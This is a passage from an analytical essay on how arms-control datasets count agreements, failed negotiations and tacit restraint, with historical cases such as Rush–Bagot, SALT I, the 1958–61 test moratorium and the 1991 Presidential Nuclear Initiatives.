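Lists of agreements also differ on whether to include non-proliferation treaties and worldwide bans. *Arms Control and Arms Race*, an encyclopedia article, distinguishes measures that particular adversaries tailor to their own military competition from general measures meant to cover every state. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty is general, and so is the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vaynman also counts. Lippert omits non-proliferation treaties and humanitarian bans because they bind allies and adversaries alike. The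 tailored agreements, although fewer, are surely the better reference class for predicting whether two particular rivals will limit a weapon they are both building.

Compilers also have to decide when a change to an old agreement makes a new one. Members of the CFE Treaty signed an adapted version in 1999. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began with three protocols, on subjects such as mines and incendiary weapons, and its members later added two more and amended one. A compiler could count the convention as one agreement or half a dozen. Bernauer and colleagues enter each new treaty separately, but when an existing organisation gains new powers, they raise its score instead of adding an entry. They raised the scores of 12 of the 55 organisations once and that of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe twice. Their total therefore rises when rivals deepen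 their cooperation through new treaties, but not when they do so inside an existing organisation.

The lists cover more than agreements between adversaries. Vaynman deliberately includes agreements between states on good terms, reasoning that an ally may later become an adversary. AMC Data may also contain promises that one government made alone, since Schwab, in *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, had to filter out unilateral agreements before analysing the data.

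Restricting the list to rivals helps less than one would expect. Bernauer and colleagues took 125 pairs of states that had been strategic rivals at some time since 1939 and followed each pair to 2006, even if the rivalry had ended long before. Their examples therefore include an air-defence programme that the United States and West Germany set up in 1989, after more than thirty years as allies. The choice suits a study of how enemies make peace, but the resulting 5,959 dyad-years, about 48 for each pair, include long periods of friendship, so dividing the number of agreements by that figure would not show how often active rivals agree.

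### Four agreements under four rules

The effect of these choices is easiest to see in individual cases.

During the War of 1812, Britain and the United States competed to build warships on the Great Lakes. In the Rush–Bagot Agreement of April 1817, each agreed to keep no more than four small vessels on the lakes, with one cannon apiece. This is among the clearest nineteenth-century cases of two rivals negotiating an equal limit on weapons they had both been building.

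The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 cut Germany's army to 100,000 men, banned the country from having submarines or an air force, and demilitarised the Rhineland. These limits were far more severe than Rush–Bagot's, but they applied only to Germany, which accepted them under threat of invasion.

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced two agreements, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on the same day in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two missile-defence sites. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. A protocol signed in 1974 cut the permitted missile-defence sites to one each. Someone compiling a list could therefore count these documents as one, two or three agreements.

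In February 1999, the year after both tested nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan signed the Lahore Declaration and an accompanying memorandum. They promised to consult on nuclear doctrine, warn each other of ballistic missile tests and reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war, but they did not agree to cut any weapons.

The table applies three published rules to these cases, and a narrower one that counts only negotiated limits on both sides' forces. Some of the compilers' own entries may differ.

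| Agreement | Vaynman | Bernauer and colleagues | Lippert | Negotiated limits on both sides' forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush–Bagot (1817) | Yes | No: before 1945 | No: before 1918 and outside Europe | Yes |
| Versailles (1919) | Yes | No: before 1945 | Yes | No: imposed, and on one side only |
| SALT I (1972) | Yes | Yes | No: nuclear | Yes |
| Lahore (1999) | Yes | Probably | No: outside Europe, and no limit on forces | No: no limit on forces |
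| Total | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Two of the rules give the same total, but SALT I is the only agreement included under both. Similar totals are therefore weak evidence that two datasets agree. A researcher comparing datasets would have to match the entries one by one, and a list that doesn't name its agreements is of little use for that.

Lahore probably counts under the second rule, but this is uncertain because Bernauer and colleagues worked mainly from the United Nations Treaty Series, which may not include a political declaration. They also score each measure from 1 to 5 by how costly a signal it sends. A single exchange of information scores 1, a single act of restraint 2, regular exchanges of information 3, lasting restraint with verification 4, and joint defence or foreign policy 5. Lahore would probably score 3 and SALT I 4. NATO scores 5, which makes sense on a scale of confidence but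 would be odd on a scale of arms control.

The narrow rule in the last column best fits the question of how often racing rivals agree to stop. But it excludes an agreement that might have prevented a catastrophe between India and Pakistan, bitter rivals with new nuclear weapons. Schelling and Halperin would have called that agreement arms control. A sensible compromise is to keep the broad list and add a column for whether each agreement limits forces, so that users can calculate the rate both ways.

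### One treaty, many pairs

Counting dyads, or pairs of states, instead of treaties gives a much larger total, because a treaty with *n* members creates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Rush–Bagot, with two members, creates one pair, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, with five, creates ten.

The CFE Treaty produces 231 pairs of states, because 16 members of NATO and six of the Warsaw Pact signed it in 1990. The treaty was meant to stop either alliance from massing tanks and artillery for a surprise attack on the other, but only 96 of the pairs have one member from each alliance. Another 120 pairs lie inside NATO and 15 inside the Warsaw Pact. Removing the pairs of allies would still not isolate the rivals, because it would keep Luxembourg and Bulgaria, which had no quarrel of their own, and exclude Greece and Turkey, which had a serious one but both belonged to NATO.

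Worldwide treaties create even more pairs. The Chemical Weapons Convention, with 193 members, creates 18,528. If the other 224 agreements on a list like Vaynman's were all bilateral, this convention would supply almost 99 percent of the pairs, and any average over them would mostly describe it.

Bernauer and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by counting a treaty only for pairs on their list of rivals, starting in the first year when both had signed. This rule works well for dating agreements, but it can still count the same restraint twice. India and Pakistan issued a joint declaration against chemical weapons in 1992 and both signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, so the pair gets a bilateral and a multilateral entry on the same subject within months. The dataset also has no exit dates for treaties, so it could still count the ABM Treaty after the United States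 withdrew in 2002.

For a base rate, it seems best to count a treaty only for rivals who were competing over the weapons it limits. Otherwise, the result would depend on how many members each treaty has. This approach takes a few hundred judgements, which is manageable. Reference works can supply the treaty data. For instance, SIPRI's *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2019) groups treaties as universal, regional or bilateral and lists their parties and signatories.

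### Signature and ratification

Signing a treaty usually doesn't bind a state to carry it out. Most treaties also require ratification, in which the state formally confirms its consent, often after a vote in its legislature. Bernauer and colleagues date agreements from signature, which they regard as the first clear commitment. They note that any other choice would have meant studying how each country's law makes treaties binding. Kreps records both signature and entry into force, so users can choose either date.

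The choice matters for several well-known agreements. Woodrow Wilson signed the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate refused to approve it, and the United States made a separate peace with Germany in 1921. The Senate approved Rush–Bagot only in 1818, a year after the exchange of notes. The adapted CFE Treaty of 1999 never entered into force. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither ratified it in the next quarter-century, so the pair has an agreement only if signature is enough to count.

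Signature is probably the better measure of whether rivals could reach a bargain, since their negotiators have agreed by that point. Ratification better shows whether the bargain became law, but neither measures whether the rivals showed restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in 1979 and never ratified it, yet for several years both said they would respect its limits.

In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues used AMC Data to study the ratification gap, the share of a treaty's signatories that have not ratified it. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates weapons sales between countries, had the most such signatories, with 33 states, or 25 percent. The share was higher for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, at 28 percent, and the Outer Space Treaty, at 27 percent.

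The gap between signing and ratifying is wider among pairs of states, because a treaty binds a pair only if both members ratify. If a quarter of signatories do not ratify, both states have ratified in only about 56 percent of the pairs among them.

The team then tested whether a treaty's design explains its gap. They compared treaties by the number of verification mechanisms, by whether they had procedures for compliance and disputes, and by whether they were bilateral or multilateral. None of these had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, whereas one would expect larger gaps if intrusive inspections deterred legislatures. The team concluded that a treaty's design says very little about whether states will follow through, and said they were more confident in this negative finding than in any other.

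That is too strong a conclusion from a null result. With 128 agreements, a correlation has to exceed about 0.17 to be significant at the 5 percent level. If verification data were available for only a quarter of them, it would have to exceed about 0.35. (*Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues, another team at the same event, scores verification for 31 agreements.) A moderate effect of design could easily go unnoticed. The number of mechanisms is also a crude measure of intrusiveness, since two exchanges of paperwork count for more than one inspection of a missile silo.

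Negotiators also design treaties with ratification in mind. American officials know that they need two-thirds of the Senate, and they presumably drop provisions that would lose the vote. Treaties that reach signature have already been through this selection, so the list can't show how harsher versions would have fared. The gap also excludes states that never signed. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* page charts a broader "commitment gap" for some treaties, which counts every eligible country that has not committed itself and might give a different answer.

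The team puts the gap for the 2015 Iran nuclear deal at 100 percent. They explain that its negotiators designed it as a political agreement so that it would not need the Senate's approval. No government signed it either, so it has no signatories who failed to ratify. It also had unusually intrusive inspections. If the team left it in their test, it would have made verification look worse for ratification than it was, and removing it might strengthen the weak positive relationship they found between the two.

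A longer project would have fixed problems like these. Andersson Sundén and colleagues did the work at a research sprint in April 2026, where about 60 people in more than 20 teams spent two days with the Uppsala data. They acknowledge that some of their membership figures may differ from current United Nations records. By their account, those records show that 25 of 143 states have yet to ratify the Arms Trade Treaty (17 percent) and 21 of 95 have yet to ratify the nuclear ban treaty (22 percent). Changing a headline figure from 25 percent to 17 could affect a correlation as weak as theirs.

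The team attributes the gap to domestic politics. This may well be right, but they based it on earlier research and individual cases, such as the Senate's rejection of the test-ban treaty in 1999, and did not test it against the data. They see the same two steps in AI governance, where governments issued joint declarations at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 that resemble signatures without ratification. But the declarations are more like the Iran deal than the Arms Trade Treaty, because they were non-binding from the start and legislatures had nothing to ratify.

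## Recording failed talks and rivalries that never negotiated

The Uppsala list contains 128 agreements but doesn't show whether they came from 150 attempts or 2,000. A researcher also needs records of refused proposals and collapsed talks to calculate a success rate, and of rivalries in which nobody proposed anything to find out how often rivals agree at all. Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, found that 35 of 43 negotiations since 1945, about four in five, ended in an agreement. This can be true even if arms control is exceedingly rare, as Coe and Vaynman say, provided governments mostly negotiate when they expect to succeed.

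Explaining why talks succeed also requires data on talks that failed. If 15 of 20 treaties provide for inspections, but negotiators also offered inspections in 30 of 40 talks that collapsed, the high share among treaties doesn't suggest that inspections help rivals agree. Scholars of military alliances faced the same problem earlier. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, added failed alliance negotiations in Europe from 1860 to 1945 to an existing database of treaties, to test whether bargaining over several issues at once makes agreement more likely. Poast's later book on why such negotiations fail includes a case study of the unsuccessful Anglo-German talks of 1901, and is discussed in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security.

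### What counts as an attempt

*To Arms Control or Not* (2010), which compares two arms races, defines negotiation as formalised discussions over weaponry by diplomatic representatives. A coder can usually check whether such discussions took place. But the definition excludes offers that the other side refused to discuss, and these are surely evidence of how hard agreement was.

Counting every offer means counting some that were propaganda. In the 1950s and 1960s the United States proposed that both superpowers scrap ageing bombers. The United States would have destroyed more aircraft than the Soviet Union, but it had so many more that it would probably have come out further ahead. In December 2021 Russia made arms control proposals. Lippert and Becker note that the United States and NATO, to whom they were addressed, largely rejected them shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.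 A coder who wants to count only sincere attempts has to guess at motives in both cases. Governments can misjudge each other's motives too. In May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted much of a Western disarmament plan, and within four months the United States had withdrawn its support for its own earlier positions. It seems better to record every formal proposal and code its apparent sincerity separately.

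A single case, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, can require many of these decisions. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mining. It would also search for secret activities, and no country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union replied within a week with a plan to ban and destroy the bombs first and settle the controls later. In December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block the plan with its veto in the Security Council.

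Nelson codes this as a failed bilateral negotiation. That is reasonable, since only two of the commission's twelve members could have made the plan work. Another coder might record a multilateral negotiation, or two refused proposals, one from each side. A sceptic might record nothing, believing that neither government expected the other to accept.

The plan is also difficult to match to an arms race. Both countries were demobilising in 1946, and *To Arms Control or Not* dates the start of two-sided nuclear rivalry to 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb. A researcher who counted only attempts made during a race would therefore leave out the plan, even though it is a famous example of a refused proposal.

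### One attempt or several

In 1986 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev exchanged at least five letters with different proposals for limiting nuclear weapons or missile defences, and then met at Reykjavik in October. They came close to agreeing to abolish whole categories of nuclear weapons, but Reagan would not accept the limits Gorbachev wanted on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme. Gorbachev had wanted a breakthrough at the meeting, while Reagan said on the flight to Iceland that there was no plan to sign anything substantive. Fourteen months after Reykjavik, they signed the INF Treaty.

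A researcher who counts proposals could record five failures before the Reykjavik summit began. One who counts meetings would record a single failure at Reykjavik, and one who follows the negotiation to its end would record a success. The INF talks could count as one attempt or two, because the Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983 and returned to arms talks only in 1985. Vaynman discusses 1981–1983 and 1985–1987 separately. The success rate is 50 percent if the talks count as two attempts and 100 percent if they count as one.

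Failed talks are especially hard to date because no signing ceremony marks their end. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union last met to discuss a comprehensive nuclear test ban in November 1980, and the Reagan administration decided in 1982 not to resume. Nelson dates the end of the talks to 1981. The start can be just as unclear. Formal negotiations on the 1996 test-ban treaty began in 1994, but governments had been discussing a ban since the 1950s, so the treaty took either two years or about four decades, depending on which start is counted.

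This matters for Nelson's advice on when to give up. About three-quarters of the negotiations ended within four years, and only half of those that ended in the following six years succeeded. Nelson suggests that officials might reduce their efforts after four years. But only about eleven of the 43 cases lasted that long, and successful and failed negotiations ended at a similar pace. A different rule for dating the start of talks could easily change the result.

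One workable rule is to treat all talks between the same parties on the same weapon as one attempt, unless they stop for more than, say, two years. The two-year gap is arbitrary, but other researchers can apply the rule and check how the results change with a different gap.

### Forty-three negotiations

Nelson's cases run from 1945 to 2010 and all involve the United States. The eight failures appear to be the Baruch Plan, the 1958 conference on surprise attack, three Carter-era talks (on anti-satellite weapons, arms sales and a test ban), the sixteen-year negotiation over conventional forces in central Europe, the 1985 Geneva summit and the 1986 Reykjavik summit. The dissertation gives the success rate as 78 percent, but 35 successes in 43 cases is 81 percent.

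Counting the same cases under different rules changes the rate a good deal. Each "also" in the table adds to the rule in the row above.

| Rule | Agreements | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson's coding | 35 | 43 | 81% |
| Count SALT I once instead of twice | 34 | 42 | 81% |
| Also treat the two summits as part of the missile talks that later succeeded | 34 | 40 | 85% |
| Also treat the failed talks on European forces and a test ban as early rounds of the CFE and test-ban treaties | 34 | 38 | 89% |
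| Nelson's coding, but only US–Soviet talks on limiting weapons, tests or arms sales, up to 1991 | 8 | 13 | 62% |

The last row comes closest to measuring whether rivals agree to stop racing. It leaves out hotlines and rules for avoiding accidents, which were easier to agree on, and treaties signed after the Soviet Union dissolved. It also leaves out some successes that were never agreements between rivals, such as COCOM, a committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. But all 13 attempts come from one pair of countries, so the 62 percent is little evidence of how other rivals would fare.

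Nelson also found that multilateral negotiations succeeded more often than bilateral ones, in 19 of 22 cases (86 percent) compared with 16 of 21 (76 percent). Nelson suggested that having more participants may add to the political will to finish. The gap nearly disappears if the two summits are excluded, which raises the bilateral figure to 16 of 19, or 84 percent.

Differences between subjects of negotiation may be more informative. All five negotiations on nuclear proliferation succeeded, compared with eight of eleven on limiting nuclear weapons and four of seven on restricting nuclear tests. Nelson suggests that test bans are harder because they stop a state from developing new weapons, while a state that accepts a limit on numbers may still be able to deter an attack. The numbers are small, and some of the categories are puzzling. Nelson reports only three successes in eight negotiations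 on sea and space, but governments concluded at least four agreements in that category: the Outer Space Treaty, the Seabed Treaty, the Moon Agreement and an agreement on incidents at sea. Student assistants coded the cases, and Nelson acknowledges that a second, independent coding would have been ideal.

Kreps uses the proposed agreement as the unit instead of the negotiation. The data could be used to calculate what share of the proposals governments signed, but the published description doesn't give that figure. A complete list of proposals would be hard to compile, since two leaders made so many in their letters from a single year. Researchers also need to check how success is defined in a dataset. In *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, for example, "failure" means that a concluded agreement later turned out badly.

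Vaynman instead includes pairs of states that had no agreement, whether or not they had tried for one. This allows a comparison of pairs that signed with pairs that did not, but pairs without an agreement can have very different relationships. Vaynman points out that two governments that trust each other may limit their forces informally, without the expense of monitoring, while two that expect cheating may see no point in signing anything. Such data can also record sixteen years of failed talks in the same way as sixteen years without any talks.

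### A naval race without diplomacy

Britain and France competed at sea from 1840 to 1866 without negotiating over their fleets. *To Arms Control or Not* compares this race with the US–Soviet nuclear competition, in which arms were on the diplomatic agenda almost from the start.

France had traditionally accepted a navy two-thirds the size of Britain's, but it began to seek parity after a diplomatic crisis over Syria in 1840. It turned first to steam, which threatened to make Britain's many sailing ships obsolete, and later to armoured ships. By early 1859 the British government was reporting that France had completed as many steam battleships as Britain. Britain had three panics about a French invasion, but it eventually outbuilt France and regained its three-to-two advantage by 1866.

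The article considers three explanations for the difference between the races. The first is that negotiators might agree more easily if both sides could say what forces were equivalent, but rapid changes in technology made this difficult in both races. The second is that good intelligence might help, but French shipbuilding was hard to hide and Britain still did not negotiate. Knowing what France was building may even have made talks seem unnecessary. The article favours the third explanation, the rivals' wider relationship. Britain and France fought as allies in the Crimean War and negotiated a trade agreement during their naval race, so the race did little damage to the rest of their diplomacy. Washington and Moscow saw their arms race as part of a conflict that could destroy them both, and used arms talks to manage it.

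This account is plausible, but two cases are weak evidence for it. They were chosen because their outcomes were so different, and they also differ in many other ways, including whether nuclear weapons existed. The article raises the possibility that nineteenth-century governments regarded armaments as outside the scope of diplomacy. If so, we can learn little from races of that period about the chances of agreement now. But Britain had negotiated the Rush–Bagot limits with the United States in 1817, so the idea of negotiating arms limits was at least available.

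France also invited Britain to monitor its dockyards in 1853 and 1861, and Britain refused both times. Under the article's definition, this was not negotiation. But Vaynman and others count such measures as arms control, and a researcher who agreed with them and included refused offers would record two failed attempts. The same difficulty arises with India and Pakistan. The article describes negotiated cooperation as apparently missing from their nuclear competition, although they had signed the Lahore agreement eleven years earlier.

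Arms races without talks are also easier to overlook. The article cites a history of great-power diplomacy that found a "virtual absence of any serious arms race" in the early nineteenth century. A coder working from budgets might also miss part of the race between Britain and France, because both countries' defence spending fell between 1847 and 1851.

### Secret talks, and talks that never start

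Any list of attempts at agreement will miss some secret talks, and it will probably miss more that failed than succeeded. In 2013 American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman, and the public learned of the meetings when their governments announced an interim nuclear agreement that November. If the talks had failed, both governments would have had good reason to keep quiet about them.

Nelson's methods add to this problem. One source for the cases was the United Nations Treaty Series, which contains no failed talks. Nelson also excluded negotiations with too few documents or none in English, and a treaty usually produces more documents than an inconclusive meeting. The list has no separate entry for the 1964 American proposal to freeze the number of missiles and bombers, and it starts in 1945, so it misses the interwar talks on land and air forces. If the list omitted 27 failures, the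 true success rate would be 50 percent.

The other bias comes from governments that never start talks because they expect them to fail. Vaynman notes that pursuing an agreement often seems unrealistic when competition is intense. Suppose there are 100 rivalries whose chances of agreement are spread evenly from zero to 100 percent, and that governments negotiate only if the chance is above 60 percent, because a public failure would be embarrassing. Forty pairs will negotiate, with an average chance of 80 percent, and about 32 will agree. Suppose instead that 90 of the rivalries have no chance of agreement and the other ten each have an 80 percent chance. Only those ten pairs will negotiate, and about eight will agree. Recorded attempts succeed 80 percent of the time in both cases, but 32 percent of rivalries reach an agreement in the first case and 8 percent in the second.

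Some governments negotiate without much hope of agreement, to learn about a rival's forces or to satisfy voters and allies, and this lowers the success rate. Nelson attributes the failure of the long talks on forces in central Europe partly to a lack of interest among senior leaders. But if most negotiations had been of this kind, four in five probably would not have ended in agreement, so reluctance to start hopeless talks probably had a stronger effect on the success rate for the United States.

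A commentary in War on the Rocks disputes the advice that American negotiators should avoid issues that are non-starters for the United States. Following that advice would probably raise the country's success rate without producing any more agreements. For a forecast, separate estimates of how often a race leads to an attempt at negotiation and how often an attempt leads to an agreement, multiplied together, would be more useful. Nelson's data help only with the second rate.

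## Finding informal restraint that treaty counts leave out

From early November 1958 to the end of August 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded no nuclear weapons, although they had signed no agreement to stop. A list like Vaynman's, which requires a written text, leaves out this 34-month pause. The pause was a case of tacit restraint, in which rivals keep to limits without a written agreement, each on the condition that the other does the same. If such cases are common, treaty lists make arms control look rarer than it is.

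### How a limit can hold without a treaty

Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960 during the test moratorium, suggested that a government can propose arms control simply by starting it. One side holds back, makes sure the other can see this, and says or hints that it will continue only if the other does something comparable. It then keeps holding back or returns to arming, depending on the response. Schelling thought a signature added less than people supposed, because even a treaty depends mainly on each side expecting the other to abstain only if it abstains itself.

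*Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) compared this "tacit bargaining" with negotiation and unilateral action as ways to slow an arms race. In a later article, *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke define it as an attempt to influence another state's choices through behaviour instead of diplomatic exchanges. They cite a proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin, under which the United States would send half its missile submarines to the Antarctic, pile 20 metres of earth over half its missile silos and mothball half its bombers. The Soviet Union would then have six weeks to do the same, and if it did, the arrangement would become permanent.

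Few governments have tried anything so dramatic. *Arms Control without Treaties* (Bunn and Holloway 1998) describes three more modest ways to begin, using the example of taking warheads off missiles. A state could remove 50 warheads, invite its rival to respond in some way, and remove more even if no response came at first. It could remove 50, ask for nothing, and wait to see what the rival did (tit-for-tat). Or it could offer to remove 100 if the rival did the same. Most of the successful cases Bunn and Holloway found were of this last kind and usually followed private talks, so they were fairly close to ordinary negotiation.

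Rivals who can't discuss details also have fewer limits to choose from. Schelling argued that a tacit limit has to be simple and obvious. Two governments might both decide to stop all nuclear tests, but they are unlikely to arrive separately at the same rule about which sizes of bomb to test at which altitudes. The purpose has to be clear too. If a state moves its missiles to submarines so that it need not fire quickly in a crisis, its rival may think it is just building more submarines.

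### When restraint pays, and how misread signals break it

Theorists have often modelled this problem as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each year, two states decide whether to arm or hold back. Suppose a year of mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state and a year of mutual arming is worth 1. A state that arms alone gets 4, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If there were only one year, each state would do better by arming, whatever the other did.

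Over many years, the threat of retaliation can make restraint worthwhile. Let δ be the value that a state places today on a payoff of 1 next year. If each state holds back until the other arms, and then arms forever, a cheat gets 4 once and 1 a year afterwards. Restraint is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. In general, if *T* is the payoff from arming alone, *R* from mutual restraint and *P* from mutual arming, the condition is δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). Slow detection makes it harder to meet. If a cheat can arm for three years before the other side notices, δ³ has to be at least 1/3, so δ has to be at least 0.69.

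Misread signals do more damage. Downs and colleagues list four sources of uncertainty: a rival may mislead, intelligence may be poor, good intelligence may be hard to interpret, and a government may not fully control its own forces. Suppose that in any year the two states detect real cheating with probability *d* and raise a false alarm with probability *f*, and that any alarm sends both back to arming for good. With the payoffs above, restraint then pays only if

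δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2*d* − 3*f*).

With perfect monitoring, the minimum patience needed for restraint to pay is again 1/3. If the states catch half of all cheating and have a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, it rises to 0.59. If they catch 30 percent and have a 20 percent chance of a false alarm, it reaches 1, and even a very patient state would do better to cheat. Even where restraint pays, it may not last. With a 10 percent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of going ten years without one is 35 percent.

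Milder retaliation doesn't remove the problem. If both states play tit-for-tat, each copying the other's last move, a single mistake makes them take turns retaliating until another mistake interrupts the cycle. If each state is as likely to mistake arming for restraint as the reverse, in the long run both will show restraint in only a quarter of years, however rare the mistakes are.

Downs and Rocke simulated a more careful strategy, in which a state answers a friendly gesture with a smaller one. If both sides have been adding 100 missiles a year and one adds only 60, the other responds by adding 80. This limits the second side's loss if the gesture was a trick, but the first side may feel poorly rewarded. They also assumed that each state has a biased view of its rival. In a note to *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, they say that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible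 and that assuming a smaller one would be "historically naive".

The model may still be too optimistic. Fearon objects that a repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves out two basic features of arms races: weapons accumulate, and states can use them to attack. A state can respond to a year of secret testing with a year of its own tests, but it may have no chance to respond to a secret build-up large enough to defeat it.

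### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

By 1958 radioactive fallout had made nuclear testing unpopular around the world. At the end of March the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced that it would stop testing and asked the other powers to do the same. Burr and Montford recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003) that experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The next day, 22 August, Eisenhower offered in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* to suspend American tests for one year from the start of test-ban negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing.

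All three powers hurried to fit in more tests before the talks opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union kept testing for a few days afterwards. Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* on 7 November that the Soviet tests freed the United States from its offer, but that it would continue the suspension "for the time being". Had the United States played strict tit-for-tat, it would have tested again, and the moratorium would probably have ended in its first month.

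In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their suspensions of nuclear testing to the end of the year. The Soviet Union replied, according to TIME, that it would not test until another country did. As the American commitment lapsed, Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States was free to resume testing, but he promised to announce any tests in advance. For its last twenty months, the moratorium depended on little more than that promise and the Soviet one.

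Nobody built the 170 control posts, so each side had to monitor the other on its own. Schelling thought in 1960 that the Soviet Union had probably complied, except perhaps for the tests that were easiest to disguise. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research, was less sure. In the summer of 1961 he wrote in a *Letter From the Director of Defense Research and Engineering (Brown)* that the evidence could not show whether the Soviets had tested secretly since 1958, so he thought it prudent to assume that they might have. Officials who reason this way will suspect a rival even if it has complied fully.

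Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, made a related complaint in a *Memorandum From the President's Adviser on Disarmament (McCloy) to President Kennedy*, calling the situation "in effect, a test ban with no safeguards". Notes to the State Department's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council* show that Kennedy's scientific panel, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed about the intelligence. On 15 August 1961 the White House repeated Kennedy's request for a report on the dispute and asked for a statement of each position within two weeks if the differences were basic. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August that it was resuming tests.

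The first explosion came on 1 September, during the crisis over West Berlin, and the Soviet Union set off 45 in 65 days. It must have prepared for months, which the moratorium did not prevent. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the announcement, American intelligence learned of it early enough for officials to begin drafting a reply. The warning helped with public relations but didn't help the weapons laboratories. Bunn and Holloway note that Moscow justified its decision by pointing to French tests, which had begun in 1960. France had never joined the moratorium. Kennedy resumed underground tests in mid-September and atmospheric tests the following spring.

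The best evidence that the moratorium was mutual is how it ended. The United States resumed testing within about two weeks of the first new Soviet test. It hadn't paused for lack of plans or interest, since it had cut short a series of tests in 1958 and the Pentagon had pressed for more ever since. Public anger over fallout surely helped both governments to stop, but it doesn't explain why they resumed almost together.

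### Cuts in fissile material, 1964

On 20 April 1964 Lyndon Johnson and Nikita Khrushchev announced cuts in the production of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that go into nuclear weapons. Johnson ordered a further cut in enriched uranium production over four years. Together with earlier cuts, this would lower American production of enriched uranium by 40 percent and of plutonium by 20 percent. Khrushchev promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors, to substantially reduce production of uranium-235 for weapons over the next several years, and to use more fissile material for peaceful purposes. Britain announced the next day that it was ending its production of plutonium for weapons.

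The two leaders had clearly coordinated their announcements. Bunn and Holloway class the cuts as conditional reciprocity and say private American–Soviet talks led to them. But they describe the cuts as applying to production "or planned production", and cancelling a planned reactor doesn't reduce current output. Johnson also had reason to cut regardless of what Khrushchev did, because the United States was making more material than it needed. He had already announced a 25 percent cut in enriched uranium production in January.

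Neither side could check much of this. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on the Cutoff of the Production of Fissionable Materials for Weapons* examined how to verify a formal ban. The panel wanted inspectors to have extensive access to declared plants and to sites suspected of secret production. It thought this access, combined with good intelligence, could keep Soviet cheating to about 2 percent of the 1963 stockpile a year. The 1964 cuts came with no inspections. Spy satellites might show that work on a reactor had stopped, but not how much of an enrichment plant's output was going into bombs.

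The cuts had no agreed end date. Bunn and Holloway say that this kind of cooperation broke down after Khrushchev's fall in October 1964 and the escalation in Vietnam from 1965. The United States stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and did not start again, while the Soviet Union continued into the late 1980s. If each government's restraint had depended on the other's, they probably would not have diverged for so long.

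### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–92

On 27 September 1991, a month after the failed coup in Moscow, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and take nonstrategic nuclear weapons off its surface ships. It would dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and store more than 1,000 others. Bush invited a Soviet response but did not make the withdrawal depend on one. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced a similar withdrawal. Bunn and Holloway say it was expected to cover more than 10,000 weapons. Both sides also took strategic bombers and some long-range missiles off alert. Bush and Boris Yeltsin announced further cuts in January 1992.

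The initiatives had no end date and no arrangements for verification, and later talks on verifying the dismantling of warheads had produced no comprehensive agreement by 1998. American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it had promised. In June 2023 Vladimir Putin said that Russia had delivered nuclear warheads to Belarus, a former Soviet republic from which the weapons had been withdrawn, so at least part of the arrangement has been reversed.

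Gorbachev's quick and closely matching reply suggests that he was responding to Bush. But the Soviet Union was falling apart and had already begun moving weapons out of its outlying republics before Bush spoke, so it might have completed that withdrawal without any American offer. The naval part looks more like an exchange, because Soviet military leaders had complained that the United States refused to discuss cuts at sea, where it was furthest ahead, and warheads on Soviet ships were less likely than those on land to end up with a new government.

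### Telling restraint from coincidence

These cases show why a coder needs stricter rules than Bunn and Holloway's. They wanted to cover the budget cuts that followed the Cold War, so their definition of a reciprocal unilateral measure includes cuts that a state makes without expecting any particular response. That is reasonable in a study of how arsenals shrink, but a count of mutual restraint would then include any two rivals that made cuts because they ran short of money at the same time.

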